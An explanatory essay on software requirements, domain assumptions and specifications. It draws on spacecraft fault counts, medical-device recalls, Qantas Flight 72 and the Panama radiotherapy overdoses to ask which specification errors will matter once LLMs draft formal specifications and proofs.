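# What Past Requirements Failures Predict for AI-Written Formal Specifications

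## Requirements, specifications and how each is checked

A formal specification describes what a piece of software must do, in a mathematical language that a program can check. Engineers can then try to prove that the software meets the specification for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock, 2019) reports that many practitioners see promise in these techniques, known as formal methods, but find them hard to learn and too expensive. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, are changing that because they can translate English into logic and write the proofs.

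A proof starts from the specification, though, and cannot correct it. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) separates two kinds of software failure. In the first, a programmer makes a mistake. In the second, the hardware works and the software satisfies its specification, but the result is still a disaster because someone misidentified what the system had to do or reasoned wrongly about its surroundings. Failures of the second kind are common enough that engineers have decades of accident reports and fault counts on them. That record is relevant to predicting what mistakes an LLM will make when it writes the specification.

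### Requirements, domain assumptions and specifications

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out the vocabulary in the 1990s. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood what a requirement was. They start by separating the machine (a computer plus the software on it) from the environment (the part of the world where the machine is installed).

A requirement is a statement of what should be true in the world once the system is in use. When a passenger presses a button, for example, the lift should come. But lift software can't move a lift car. It can switch a motor on and off, set the motor's direction and read the floor sensors, and everything else depends on the equipment. So the engineer also needs domain assumptions, which are claims about the equipment, the surroundings or the people that hold whatever the software does. Jackson's for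 the lift include the claim that a rising car halts 8 inches after the motor switches off. The specification, finally, covers only what the machine must do at its own boundary with the world. The three fit together like this:

W, S ⊢ R

W stands for the domain assumptions (W is for "world"; Jackson writes E, for "environment"), S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that one can deduce the right side from the left. Jackson requires R to follow from W and S with no further knowledge of the environment, so W is incomplete if an engineer relies on a fact about the environment without writing it down.

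Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, work through a zoo turnstile with a coin slot. The zoo wants entries never to exceed payments. The software can't detect an entry or make anyone pay, but it can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. The specification therefore relies on two domain assumptions: each visitor has to push the barrier before entering, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Entries then never outnumber pushes, so the software only has to stop pushes from outnumbering coins. Whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins, it must lock the barrier before the next push. A hydraulic damper keeps successive pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart, so the specification allows the machine just under 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier. If the damper wears out and a second visitor can push after half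 a second, software that locks after 700 milliseconds still meets its specification, but the second visitor enters without paying.

The same structure is present in a much shorter example, which Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, use in a study of medical-device requirements: if a bolus is active and infused volume exceeds 400 mL, the alarm shall activate. (A bolus is a dose of fluid that the machine delivers in one go.) It looks like a specification already. Jackson and Zave, however, allow a specification to mention only things that the machine shares with the environment, to constrain only things that the machine controls, and to depend only on the past. What matters to the patient is the fluid that has actually gone in, and the software has no access to that. It has a number from a sensor. Pulling the sentence apart gives:

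- R: whenever a bolus is running and more than 400 mL has entered the patient, the alarm sounds.
- S: whenever the bolus flag is on and the volume reading is above 400, the software switches the alarm output on.
- W: the flag is on whenever a bolus is running; the reading is never lower than the true volume; the alarm sounds whenever its output is on.

Suppose a bolus is running and 410 mL has gone in. By W, the flag is on and the reading is at least 410. By S, the software switches the output on. By W again, the alarm sounds, as R requires. If any one of the three assumptions is missing, R no longer follows. The sensor may therefore read high, which would cause some false alarms, but it must never read low.

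### Notations that a program can check

In logic, the specification becomes

bolus_active ∧ volume > 400 → alarm_active

where ∧ means "and" and → means "if … then". An if–then formula is false in only one situation, when the condition holds and the consequence doesn't. Software that sounds the alarm all day long therefore satisfies this one. That makes it a weak specification, meaning one so permissive that a faulty program can satisfy it, and the cure is a second formula for when the alarm must stay off.

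Hall and Eiers have an LLM write such formulas for a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true together. It either returns such values or proves that none exist. Engineers can use it to test the rules themselves, before any code is written. If the domain assumptions include a pump that never delivers more than 350 mL, the solver will find no state in which the volume is above 400 mL. The alarm rule's condition can then never occur, so every program satisfies the rule vacuously. A solver can also check that the formulas don't contradict one another, which matters because contradictory assumptions imply every statement, including R.

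The formula above has no clock in it. Temporal logic adds operators for time, mainly □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"). Naumchev, Meyer and colleagues (2017), in *AutoReq*, apply it to aircraft landing gear. If the pilot's handle goes down and stays down, then eventually the gear is out and the doors are closed:

□(□ handle_down → ◇(gear_extended ∧ door_closed))

One could write the alarm requirement as □(bolus_active ∧ volume > 400 → ◇ alarm_active), but ◇ means "eventually", so an alarm that comes an hour late would satisfy the formula. Without the ◇, the formula requires the alarm in the same instant. A nurse wants neither, so the specification needs a time limit. Jackson and Zave set one for the turnstile, which must unlock within 250 milliseconds once there is a coin in credit.

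Preconditions and postconditions apply to a single routine in a program. The precondition is what must hold when other code calls the routine, and the postcondition is what the routine guarantees when it finishes. An alarm routine might have "the sensor reading is valid" as its precondition and the if–then formula as its postcondition. If the reading is invalid, the routine guarantees nothing. Naumchev and colleagues also connect this style to Jackson and Zave's scheme by marking each environment assumption "assume" and each machine property "assert". The proving tool must prove every "assert" and may treat every "assume" as true.

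### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. In NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification shows that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, while validation shows that it does its intended job in its intended environment. For medical devices, the FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* likewise bases validation on evidence that the software specifications conform to user needs and intended uses.

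*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) divides each activity into two questions, and the four match the letters above. For the alarm, the questions are as follows.

| Activity | Question | For the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the program satisfy S? | Does the code switch the output on when the flag is on and the reading is above 400? |
| Verification | Does R follow from W and S? | Is the deduction about the 410 mL sound? |
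| Validation | Is R complete and right? | Is an alarm at 400 mL what the patient needs? |
| Validation | Is W complete and right? | Does the sensor really never read low? |

In principle, a computer could answer both verification questions if people wrote everything down precisely enough. Easterbrook notes that in practice, engineers usually check by hand whether R follows from W and S, if they check it at all. He considers validation inherently subjective because it depends on someone's judgement of what the real world is like, and two competent people can disagree about that.

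Someone who says they have proved a program correct has normally answered the question in the top row. Even a perfect answer to that question leaves the other three open. If 400 were changed to 4,000 in both the specification and the code, the proof would still go through. The proof would also stay the same if the sensor were replaced with one that always reads zero, because the sensor was never part of it. Easterbrook gives the example of a door that opens for anyone with a valid password. It may protect an office well enough but fail in a care home where the residents share passwords, even though the software and specification are the same.

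Jackson's argument suggests that even a very careful team could not write W out in full. The environment is usually part of the physical world, which nobody has formalised, and any general statement about it may have an unlimited number of exceptions. A team can improve W, but no proof can show that it is complete.

### The fall in the cost of proof

For a long time, the proof itself was the laborious part. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. As of 2009, it had 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

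In August 2026, agents running Claude, Anthropic's AI model, took 11 days to write a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the proof is 13 million lines long and written in Lean, a language whose checker rejects any invalid step. According to the companion document, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, humans wrote only one of those lines, the statement of the theorem. That line serves as the specification, and a separate program confirmed that it matched the statement in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. The thousands of intermediate statements had no such safeguard, so agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. A specification for an infusion alarm is more like the intermediate statements,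 because no library has an agreed version to compare it with.

Proofs about programs have become cheap too, at least on benchmarks. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports proofs of every theorem in VeriContest, a set of program-verification problems, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. The paper leaves open how far these results carry over to customers' code, where somebody has to write the specifications from scratch. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software, including encryption and secure-connection code. The prover discharged 49,280 proof obligations, and Philipp estimates that the cost of supervision was 20 to 40 times lower than for comparable verification by hand. Some defects still got past the prover, and dealing with them required tests against known answers, trials with other software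 and human review.

Whole projects remain harder for agents than single theorems. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of 43 multi-module programs, attributes the remaining difficulty to organising work across a repository rather than to proving individual facts. Given the pace of progress over the past year, this difficulty may not last.

As a result, specifications account for more of the remaining risk, even though they are no worse than before. People will also want many more of them, and LLMs will draft a good share. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) treats writing the specification as a bottleneck separate from proof, and points out that if the specification is subtly wrong, the bug remains even after the proof succeeds. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) concludes that reviewing and testing specifications matters more once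 AI generates the proofs.

### Five ways to get the alarm wrong

Each of the errors below can occur even when a proof correctly shows that the program meets its specification. The details are invented, but all five types are found in real failures.

A missing requirement is a needed behaviour that no document states. If the volume sensor fails halfway through a bolus, the machine could stop, sound the alarm, or keep pumping and show a warning, but neither the alarm sentence nor anything else on file specifies which. If the software stores a zero for each absent reading, the condition "volume > 400" is false, so the if–then formula is true and a machine that keeps pumping silently counts as correct. Translating the alarm sentence more carefully would not fix this.

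The next type of failure is a false domain assumption. The sensor works, but it reads 10% low with one fluid. When 440 mL has entered the patient, the reading is 396 mL, and the alarm stays off until the true volume passes 444 mL. The code meets S, and S is what everyone intended, but R fails because W is false. This type overlaps with the previous one, since a dead sensor also breaks the assumption that readings are never low. A rough way to tell them apart is by whether the repair requires deciding on a behaviour that was left undecided or correcting a mistaken belief about the world.

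Large projects have requirements at several levels, with one document for the whole system and others for its parts. Suppose the system document requires that the alarm activate and the pump stop, but the software document includes only the alarm, perhaps because its writer expected the pump's own controller to stop the pump. This is a flow-down loss, a need that people recognise at one level and drop or alter at the next. An LLM that receives only the software document can translate it perfectly and still produce a specification that omits the pump requirement. Someone has to compare the two documents to notice the loss.

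An ambiguous requirement has two or more reasonable readings that lead to different behaviour. "Exceeds 400 mL" most naturally means volume > 400, but a drafter who thinks of 400 as the limit may well write volume ≥ 400. A solver can find the one case where the two formulas disagree, which is when the bolus is active, the volume is exactly 400 mL and the alarm is off. This difference matters if 400 mL is also the standard full dose, because the second version then sounds the alarm at the end of every normal bolus, and staff learn to ignore it.

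The last type runs in the opposite direction, from the code to the specification. A programmer has typed 4000 where 400 should be. Someone then asks an LLM to write a formal specification for the existing program, and the model, working from the code, produces

bolus_active ∧ volume > 4000 → alarm_active

This is a misled specification, one that describes a faulty program's behaviour instead of the required behaviour. The prover correctly confirms that the code satisfies it, but the patient can receive four litres of fluid before the alarm has to sound.

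## What counts of fault origins show

To find out how often each of those five errors occurs in practice, researchers take a project's problem reports, or a collection of accidents, and assign every failure an origin, such as a missing requirement or a programming slip. The most detailed counts come from spacecraft. Missing requirements are common in all of them, but the counts differ on whether specifications or code cause more of the serious failures. Much of that difference seems to come from how people sort the failures.

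### Errors that testing caught

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, examined 387 software errors found during integration and system testing of Voyager and Galileo, NASA's probes to the outer planets. Of these, 209 were safety-related (87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo), meaning their effects could have been significant or catastrophic. Lutz traced each error to a program fault, then to the human error behind the fault, and then to the flaw in the project's working methods that made the human error likely.

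At the first level, many of the errors look like ordinary bugs. Behavioural faults, where a function exists but does the wrong thing, made up 52% of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo. The rest were operating faults (the software omits something it needed to do, often a check that its input is reasonable), conditional faults (nearly always a wrong value in a condition or limit) and interface faults (the software interacts wrongly with another part of the system). The alarm that waits for 4,000 mL would be a conditional fault. Of the conditional faults, 73% were safety-related, compared with 54% of all errors.

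At the second level, by contrast, behavioural, operating and conditional faults came mainly from errors in recognising or understanding the requirements. Nearly half of the safety-related errors in recognising requirements involved a missing requirement. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between the development team and other teams, often the systems engineers. In some cases nobody had documented how the hardware behaved, and in others the interface specification existed but had never reached the programmers. The "nearly half" figure excludes these interface faults, so the share of all 209 safety-related errors that involved a missing requirement must be smaller.

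Slightly earlier, Nakajo and Kume (1991) used a similar method to trace about 700 errors in four commercial measuring and control products, as Cramer (2022) recounts in *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships*. Most of the errors came from four kinds of misunderstanding. Two concerned hardware or software interfaces, and two concerned what the system or one of its modules was supposed to do. The structured design methods of the time reduced the interface errors but did little to prevent the misunderstandings about function.

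Ten years after the Voyager and Galileo study, *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2003) examined 326 anomaly reports from the testing of NASA's twin Mars Exploration Rovers. Testers write an anomaly report whenever the software behaves unexpectedly, even if it is not at fault. Lutz and Mikulski independently classified every report, then resolved their differences. They found that 65 reports (20%) involved "requirements discovery", meaning either a new requirement or new knowledge about an existing one.

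In 27 of the 65 reports that make up that 20%, the software was right and the tester had misunderstood what it was supposed to do. The project changed nothing in 22 of those cases. The other 38 reports, or 12% of the total, exposed needs that nobody had stated. Engineers met 35 of these needs by changing the software and three by changing the operating procedures. Many of the 35 concerned timing or start-up, such as one component's need to wait until a motor had finished its first move.

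### Errors that reached operation

The errors discussed so far were all caught in time. Seeing which errors survive checking requires counts from systems already in use.

Lutz and Mikulski have the closest thing to a direct comparison between testing and flight, because they applied the same classification to 189 in-flight reports from seven other spacecraft, limited to the most critical ones. Requirements discovery accounted for 25 of them (13%), and in 18 (10%) the project had to add a requirement, 11 times in software and seven times in a procedure. Among anomalies that engineers fixed by changing the flight software, missing requirements account for 35 of 160 in testing (22%) and 11 of 44 in flight (25%). These shares are similar, although the testing reports came from one project and covered every severity, while the in-flight reports were the most critical ones from seven others.

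The kind of requirement does change between testing and flight. In testing, the gaps were mostly subtle dependencies between components. In flight, four of the 11 new software requirements compensated for hardware that had failed or degraded, such as a damaged solar array that could not deploy properly. The other seven dealt with unusual events, such as a burst of debris that temporarily blinded a spacecraft. These may not all count as specification errors. Nobody could have written a requirement for that particular solar array before it was damaged, though somebody might have asked what the software should do if an array failed to deploy.

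Specification faults account for a much larger share in collections of accidents. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analysed 34 incidents involving control systems. The analysis is usually cited from HSE's *Out of control* (2003), but it is unchanged from the 1995 edition, so the incidents are more than thirty years old. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of them. Changes after commissioning caused 20%, design and implementation 15%, operation and maintenance 15%, and installation and commissioning 6%. With only 34 incidents, those percentages correspond to 15, 7, 5, 5 and 2 cases.

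NASA's collection is larger and more recent. Prokop's *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (2023) describes 47 incidents, and a later version, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, extends the list to 55, from a lost Venus probe in 1962 to a bad command sent to Voyager 2 in 2023. About 90% are from aerospace, and the rest are well-known medical and commercial cases. Two NASA teams spent two years finding the incidents and then asked the same set of questions about each. They judged that adding some code could have averted the problem in 22 of the 55 incidents (40%). The later paper's table lists 10 incidents (18%) as problems of traditional computer science or simply poor programming, although its abstract gives 16%.

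One incident, an Amazon server outage, is in both categories, so 24 of the 55 are in neither. In 11 of these 24, the teams located the error in the existing code or logic, and in six it was in configuration data. In another six, somebody sent a wrong command, and one came from sensor input. The largest group in the best-known recent count is therefore neither missing code nor bad programming.

### A mission where coding faults came first

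Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill (2016), in *Software Faults, Failures, and Fixes*, report results that do not fit the accident collections. They examined 2,500 reports from ten years of work on a single large NASA mission with millions of lines of code. Only 3% of the reports, or about 75, came from orbit, and coding faults caused 53% of those. Requirements faults made up a smaller share in orbit than during development and testing. Coding faults also caused almost half of the safety-critical failures, which made up less than 9% of the total.

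This is strong evidence against the view that specification errors are the ones that escape detection. The dataset is much larger than a list of famous accidents, and it includes a project's routine failures as well as its interesting ones.

The criterion for including reports in the dataset may be part of the explanation. Each report records software that failed, or might fail, to conform to a requirement, and software can't violate a requirement that nobody wrote. The criterion probably excluded some specification errors. It can't have excluded all of them, because requirements faults were among the three most common types, along with coding faults and data problems.

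How researchers label errors probably matters more. Suppose a programmer misreads a requirement and writes code that does the wrong thing. In Lutz's scheme, this is a behavioural fault at the first level and a requirements error at the second. Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill give each report a single fault type, and "coding fault" would be a natural choice. The two studies look fairly similar at Lutz's first level, where behavioural faults account for about half of the safety-related errors. The repairs on the later mission also suggest that requirements were involved more often than the labels imply. Engineers changed the requirements alone in 39% of cases, the code alone in 33%, and both in 14%.

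Labelling doesn't easily explain the fall in requirements faults in orbit, because Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill used the same labels before and after launch. A more likely reason is that this mission was good at finding requirements faults early. It had an independent verification and validation team, and analysis, as opposed to testing, found almost half of all the problems. Analysis found more faults of every type than testing did, except coding faults, of which testing found 50% and analysis 39%. On a project with less analysis, more requirements faults might have reached orbit. *Mars Code* (2014) also gives some support for taking coding faults seriously. It sorts the anomalies of past space missions by root cause and lists basic coding and design errors among the main concerns.

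### Medical devices and their recall codes

Medicine has far more data, but most of it can't be used to answer the question. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigns each medical device recall a root-cause code, such as "software design". *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* counts these codes for devices cleared through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is equivalent to one already on sale. Software design accounts for 6% of the roughly 43,000 recalls. It accounts for 32% of recalls of devices that involve software, and 42% of recalls of devices that use AI or machine learning, though there were only about 160 of those.

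A label like "software design" could cover a missing requirement, a false assumption about the patient or a mistyped limit. The same is true of the simpler counts. *Evidence-based clinical engineering* reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues found 1,210 computer-related recalls among 5,294 from 2006 to 2011, and that software bugs accounted for 64% of the 1,210. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* attributes 85 of 113 recalls of AI-enabled devices to software issues. In the first quarter of 2026, according to 24x7 (2026), software was the leading cause of 24 of 219 recall events, level with mislabelling. These figures show that software regularly causes recalls, but not whether the software met its specification.

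The codes are also inconsistent. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found 27 root causes in use, some of which overlap, such as "device design" and "component design". In one recall, the manufacturer warned that a device for treating aneurysms might fracture during implantation, but for unclear reasons the FDA coded the cause as "process control".

A more useful, older figure comes from the FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation*, which covers 3,140 recalls from 1992 to 1998. The FDA attributed 242 of them to software, and in 192 of those (79%), the defect came from a change the manufacturer made after the product was on sale. HSE's figure for changes after commissioning is much lower, at 20%, but both figures are a reason to look at modifications separately. Someone who modifies an old system has to know which of its original assumptions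 still hold, and often nobody wrote those assumptions down.

### How much the numbers can bear

Small counts have wide margins of error. A 95% interval gives the range of true shares that are reasonably compatible with a count, assuming the cases are a random sample of all similar cases. The table uses Wilson's formula, which works better than the textbook formula for small samples.

| Source | Cases | Caught or escaped | Result | 95% interval |
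|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lutz and Mikulski | 326 test reports, one project | Caught | 12% needed a new requirement | 9–16% |
| Lutz and Mikulski | 189 critical flight reports, seven spacecraft | Escaped | 10% needed a new requirement | 6–15% |
| Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill | About 75 reports from orbit, one mission | Escaped | 53% were coding faults | 42–64% |
| HSE | 34 control-system incidents | Escaped | 44% had inadequate specification as primary cause | 29–61% |
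| Prokop | 55 incidents, mostly aerospace | Escaped | 40% involved missing code | 28–53% |
| Prokop | The same 55 incidents | Escaped | 18% were programming errors | 10–30% |

The rows in the results column don't all measure the same thing, so they aren't directly comparable. Two are shares of everything that surprised an operator or a tester, and others are shares of accidents bad enough to become well known.

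Comparisons within one dataset are safer but still fragile. HSE lists 15 incidents with specification as the primary cause and five with design and implementation. If the two causes were equally common, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the difference is probably real. Specification leads the runner-up, changes after commissioning, by 15 to 7, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 13% of the time. In Prokop's table, 21 incidents involve only missing code and nine involve only a programming error. The probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is also about 4%, but it rises to 10% if a single incident moves from missing code to programming error.

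So it matters a great deal whether the incidents are grouped correctly, and some of the groupings are questionable. Prokop's table lists the 1996 loss of the Ariane 5 rocket as a programming error with no missing code, whereas Easterbrook (2005) traces it to reused Ariane 4 software and an analysis that had found the fatal overflow physically impossible. Code to handle the overflow could have saved the rocket, so the answer to the teams' own question should arguably have been yes. The Soviet Mars probe Phobos 1 is also marked "no", even though the table attributes its loss to an "unchecked" command, and a check is code. If both were counted as missing code, the share would be 44%.

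The share could also be lower, because the teams judged that nine of the 22 missing-code incidents were "unknown-unknowns", which nobody could have discovered beforehand with reasonable effort. Without those nine, the share is 13 of 55, or 24%. These judgement calls move the figure between 24% and 44%, a range nearly as wide as the statistical interval, which doesn't account for them. The share also depends on which cases a researcher happens to find. Among the original 47 incidents, 36% involved missing code (the abstract of that version gives 30%), but five of the eight that Prokop added later did.

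### Mars Climate Orbiter and the problem of hindsight

Mars Climate Orbiter is probably the best example of how hard this sorting can be. NASA lost the spacecraft in 1999 because ground software calculated the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds, but the navigation software treated the results as newton-seconds. This made each value too small by a factor of about 4.45, and the spacecraft came in too low at Mars.

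This often appears among examples of specification failures. But as Dr. Dobb's recounts from the official investigation, the project had a software interface specification and a well-defined testing process. That specification called for metric units. In the terms of the previous section, then, S was right and the program didn't satisfy it. That is a verification failure, and it is what a proof of the program is supposed to catch. (The formal specification would have to include the units, however. If it says only that the output is a real number, then a value in pounds passes.)

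Prokop's table lists the error's location as "data" and classifies it as neither missing code nor a programming error. Lutz would presumably have called it an interface fault and looked for a breakdown in communication between two teams. It could also fall under HSE's "design and implementation" category. All of these classifications are reasonable, but only some would count the error as a specification error.

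Experts studying a single company's projects have had the same trouble. NASA (2013) describes a workshop at which Lockheed Martin's engineers looked for the root causes of problems across many programmes. They expected to find a handful but found 130, and a second attempt didn't shorten the list much.

Accident reports may also lack the information researchers need. Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies accidents, found that several reports on spacecraft accidents blamed the software but never investigated how it was developed. Prokop doesn't try to establish root causes, such as why the software was written as it was. She notes that in all of these incidents it arguably "performed exactly as programmed".

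With hindsight, one can write a requirement that would have prevented almost any accident. Prokop gives the example of F-22 fighters whose computers crashed in 2007 when the aircraft crossed the international date line. Somebody could have required the software's calculations to allow for that crossing, but she doubts that real requirements documents are ever detailed enough to include such things. She suggests that a realistic test flight might have been a better way to find the problem. "Missing code" in her table therefore doesn't always mean that the requirements omitted something a competent author should have stated.

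Case selection biases the counts in the same direction. Prokop's teams could include only incidents with credible published accounts, which strange failures are more likely to get than routine bugs. HSE chose its case studies to raise awareness and describes them as showing that obvious defects could have been prevented, and bad specifications illustrate that very well. Neither collection is a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger than the intervals in the table.

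### An ordering of error types

Counts of fault origins don't settle whether specifications or code cause more serious failures. The answer depends on the project, what the dataset includes and how far back the researcher traces each failure's causes.

The counts are more consistent about which specification errors are common, with missing requirements ranking first. Lutz found them in nearly half of the safety-related errors in recognising requirements. On the Mars rovers, they outnumbered cases in which a tester had misunderstood an existing requirement by 38 to 27. Lutz and Mikulski also cite a study from outside spaceflight, in which Lauesen and Vinter examined 200 defect reports from the months after a commercial product's release. About half of the reports involved requirements defects, and the most frequent cause was a missing requirement. Because the studies differ in industry and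 method and include errors from before and after release, the high rank of missing requirements is unlikely to be an artefact of one person's categories.

Misunderstandings about interfaces and surroundings probably come next. They are prominent in Lutz's data and in Nakajo and Kume's. This group includes both false domain assumptions and flow-down losses. A programmer who doesn't know how a sensor behaves may have guessed wrong, or may never have received the document that describes it. The counts don't show which is more common.

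The role of ambiguity is harder to determine. Lutz found that vague or unsystematic specifications lay behind safety-related functional faults more than twice as often as behind other functional faults. But the later cases of confusion that Lutz and Mikulski describe mostly involve correct software that surprised its users. On one spacecraft, for example, "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover and "stow" meant opening it. Nobody has counted how often two readings of one sentence led to wrong code.

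None of these datasets has a category for misled specifications. People on these projects generally wrote the requirements before the code, so there was little opportunity to copy a bug into a specification. The datasets therefore don't show how common this error will be when an LLM drafts the specification from a finished program. They also don't count faults in railway signalling software separately.

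The percentages shouldn't be applied to AI, because they are shares of failures, and a share can change without any change in how well people write specifications. If proof had prevented all ten programming errors in Prokop's table, 45 incidents would remain, 21 of them with missing code. The share with missing code would rise from 40% to 47%, even though the number of such incidents would fall by one. To estimate how often a human or an LLM leaves out a requirement, one would also need to know how many requirements they got right, which none of these studies counted.

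## Requirements that nobody wrote

A team that plans its checks from the written requirements can complete every check and still have no chance of finding a missing requirement. Testers usually go through the requirements one at a time and write tests for each. A traceability table lists every written requirement with the code that implements it and the test that covers it, so it can reveal a missing test but not a missing requirement. A proof also checks a system only against its written requirements, which is why the infusion pump that kept pumping silently after its sensor failed could count as correct.

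Basing tests on the code doesn't help much either. A tester can run every line without noticing that the code to check the sensor is missing. Prokop asks how tests based on requirements or existing code could reveal missing code. Extra code could have averted 40% of the incidents in the later, expanded NASA list. She suggests also running the software on random and abnormal inputs, which can work well, but only if somebody considers the right kind of abnormal input possible.

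### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its flight computers twice pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots or the autopilot. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigation report, explains the computers' logic in detail.

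The computers were reacting to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, so the computers push the nose down when the reading is too high. Three separate units supply the readings. On this flight, one of them began sending spikes (brief, wildly wrong values) and marking them as valid.

For most measurements, the computers use the median of the three values, which a single bad unit can't distort much. Angle of attack was an exception because of where the sensors are. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, sensors 2 and 3 can both be wrong in the same way and outvote sensor 1. The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with these protections:

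1. Compare all three values with their median 25 times a second. If one is too far off for more than a second, stop using that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. As soon as sensor 1 or 2 is too far from the median, ignore the current readings and keep using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the 1.2 seconds are over, use the average of the current readings from sensors 1 and 2 for one sample. Don't compare it with the median, and don't limit how far it can jump.
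4. Return to normal, with a limit on how quickly the average can change.

This logic can handle a sudden lasting error, a gradual drift, a single spike, or extra spikes that come and go within the 1.2 seconds. It fails if the first spike ends within a second, so that the computers don't reject the unit, and another spike is present at the moment the hold expires. Airbus's simulation of the first dive went like this:

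| Time since first spike began | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value the computers use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Spike | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° (second spike) | 2.3° | About 26° |
| 1.6 s | Back to normal | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

At 26°, two separate protections acted together and moved the elevators by 10°. The limit in step 4 normally keeps out sudden false readings, but here it slowed the return to the true reading.

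The 1.2-second hold was itself a fix for an earlier fault, and each decision in its design was reasonable on its own. Airbus had started with the algorithm from its smaller A320, which had no hold. On a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong together, and the computers rejected sensor 1, which was right. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm and added the hold. It considered 1.2 seconds the longest that the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring, so it required a fresh reading at the end of the hold.

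Airbus told the investigators that the algorithm's requirements were that no single failure could be catastrophic, that every channel of every computer had to receive all three values, and that the aircraft had to behave acceptably if one value ran away (rose or fell continuously). None covered repeated spikes. Airbus had written the functional requirements in a formal graphical language, and two teams had programmed each computer's two channels separately from the same specification. These precautions guard against mistakes in turning a specification into code, but here the code did what the specification called for.

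Airbus had foreseen in its safety assessment that a falsely high angle of attack could cause a nose-down command, but the only route it identified was two units failing at the same time, with a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus said it had considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could cope. It knew that spikes happened, but it had seen only a few per flight, and the supplier's failure analysis didn't mention frequent ones. Experience was unlikely to correct this quickly, because this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours.

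The ATSB accepts that the requirements look incomplete but doubts that calling them incomplete is a useful way to describe the problem. A requirement that the algorithm withstand any failure of a single unit might not have led Airbus to do any more analysis, since Airbus already believed that the algorithm was robust. A requirement about repeated spikes would probably have worked better, but realistically someone would have written it only after noticing the problem.

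This argument is convincing for a requirement that people check by judgement, but less so for one that a program checks. Suppose the formal requirement is that the value in use stays close to the truth whenever two units are right, whatever the third one sends. A model checker, which searches a design's possible states for a violation, wouldn't have to be given the figure of 1.2 seconds. It would have to search about 30 readings ahead, and the sequences it tried would include the pattern that caused the failure. ATSB was also sceptical of automated analysis, but largely because the tools of the time worked from lists of known failure modes.

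Even crude random testing might have been enough. If each reading from sensor 1 has a 10% chance of being a spike, one hold in ten ends on a spike, and a false value gets through roughly every 16 seconds. The difficult part was taking seriously the possibility that a unit could send wrong data that often without reporting a fault. According to the ATSB's (2011) notice on the safety issue, Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm so that wrong data from any one unit can't affect it. This is close to the general requirement above.

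### The Panama overdoses

At Panama's national cancer institute, the unforeseen input came from the staff. Radiotherapists place shielding blocks in the beam to protect healthy tissue, and a planning program calculates how long the beam must stay on to deliver the prescribed dose. The institute's program accepted at most four blocks per beam, but one oncologist wanted five. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), the physicists at first left the smallest block out of the calculation. They knew this made the dose a few per cent too low and accepted the error.

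In August 2000, they found a way around the limit by entering all the blocks as if they were one, tracing the inner edges in one loop and the outer edges in another. The program calculated an essentially correct treatment time if the loops ran in opposite directions, but a time about twice as long as it should have been if they ran in the same direction. It gave no warning, and its diagram showed the blocks in the right places either way.

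The manual allowed up to four blocks but didn't explain how to trace them. A separate section said the calculation was the same whether an outline ran clockwise or anticlockwise, so a user could easily conclude that direction never mattered.

The IAEA's experts later traced the outline of one small block in a corner of the beam as a double loop. A block there should barely affect the dose in the middle, but the error still appeared, so the number of blocks wasn't the cause. The double loop made the program underestimate the dose 10 cm below the surface by a factor of two, so the program doubled the treatment time.

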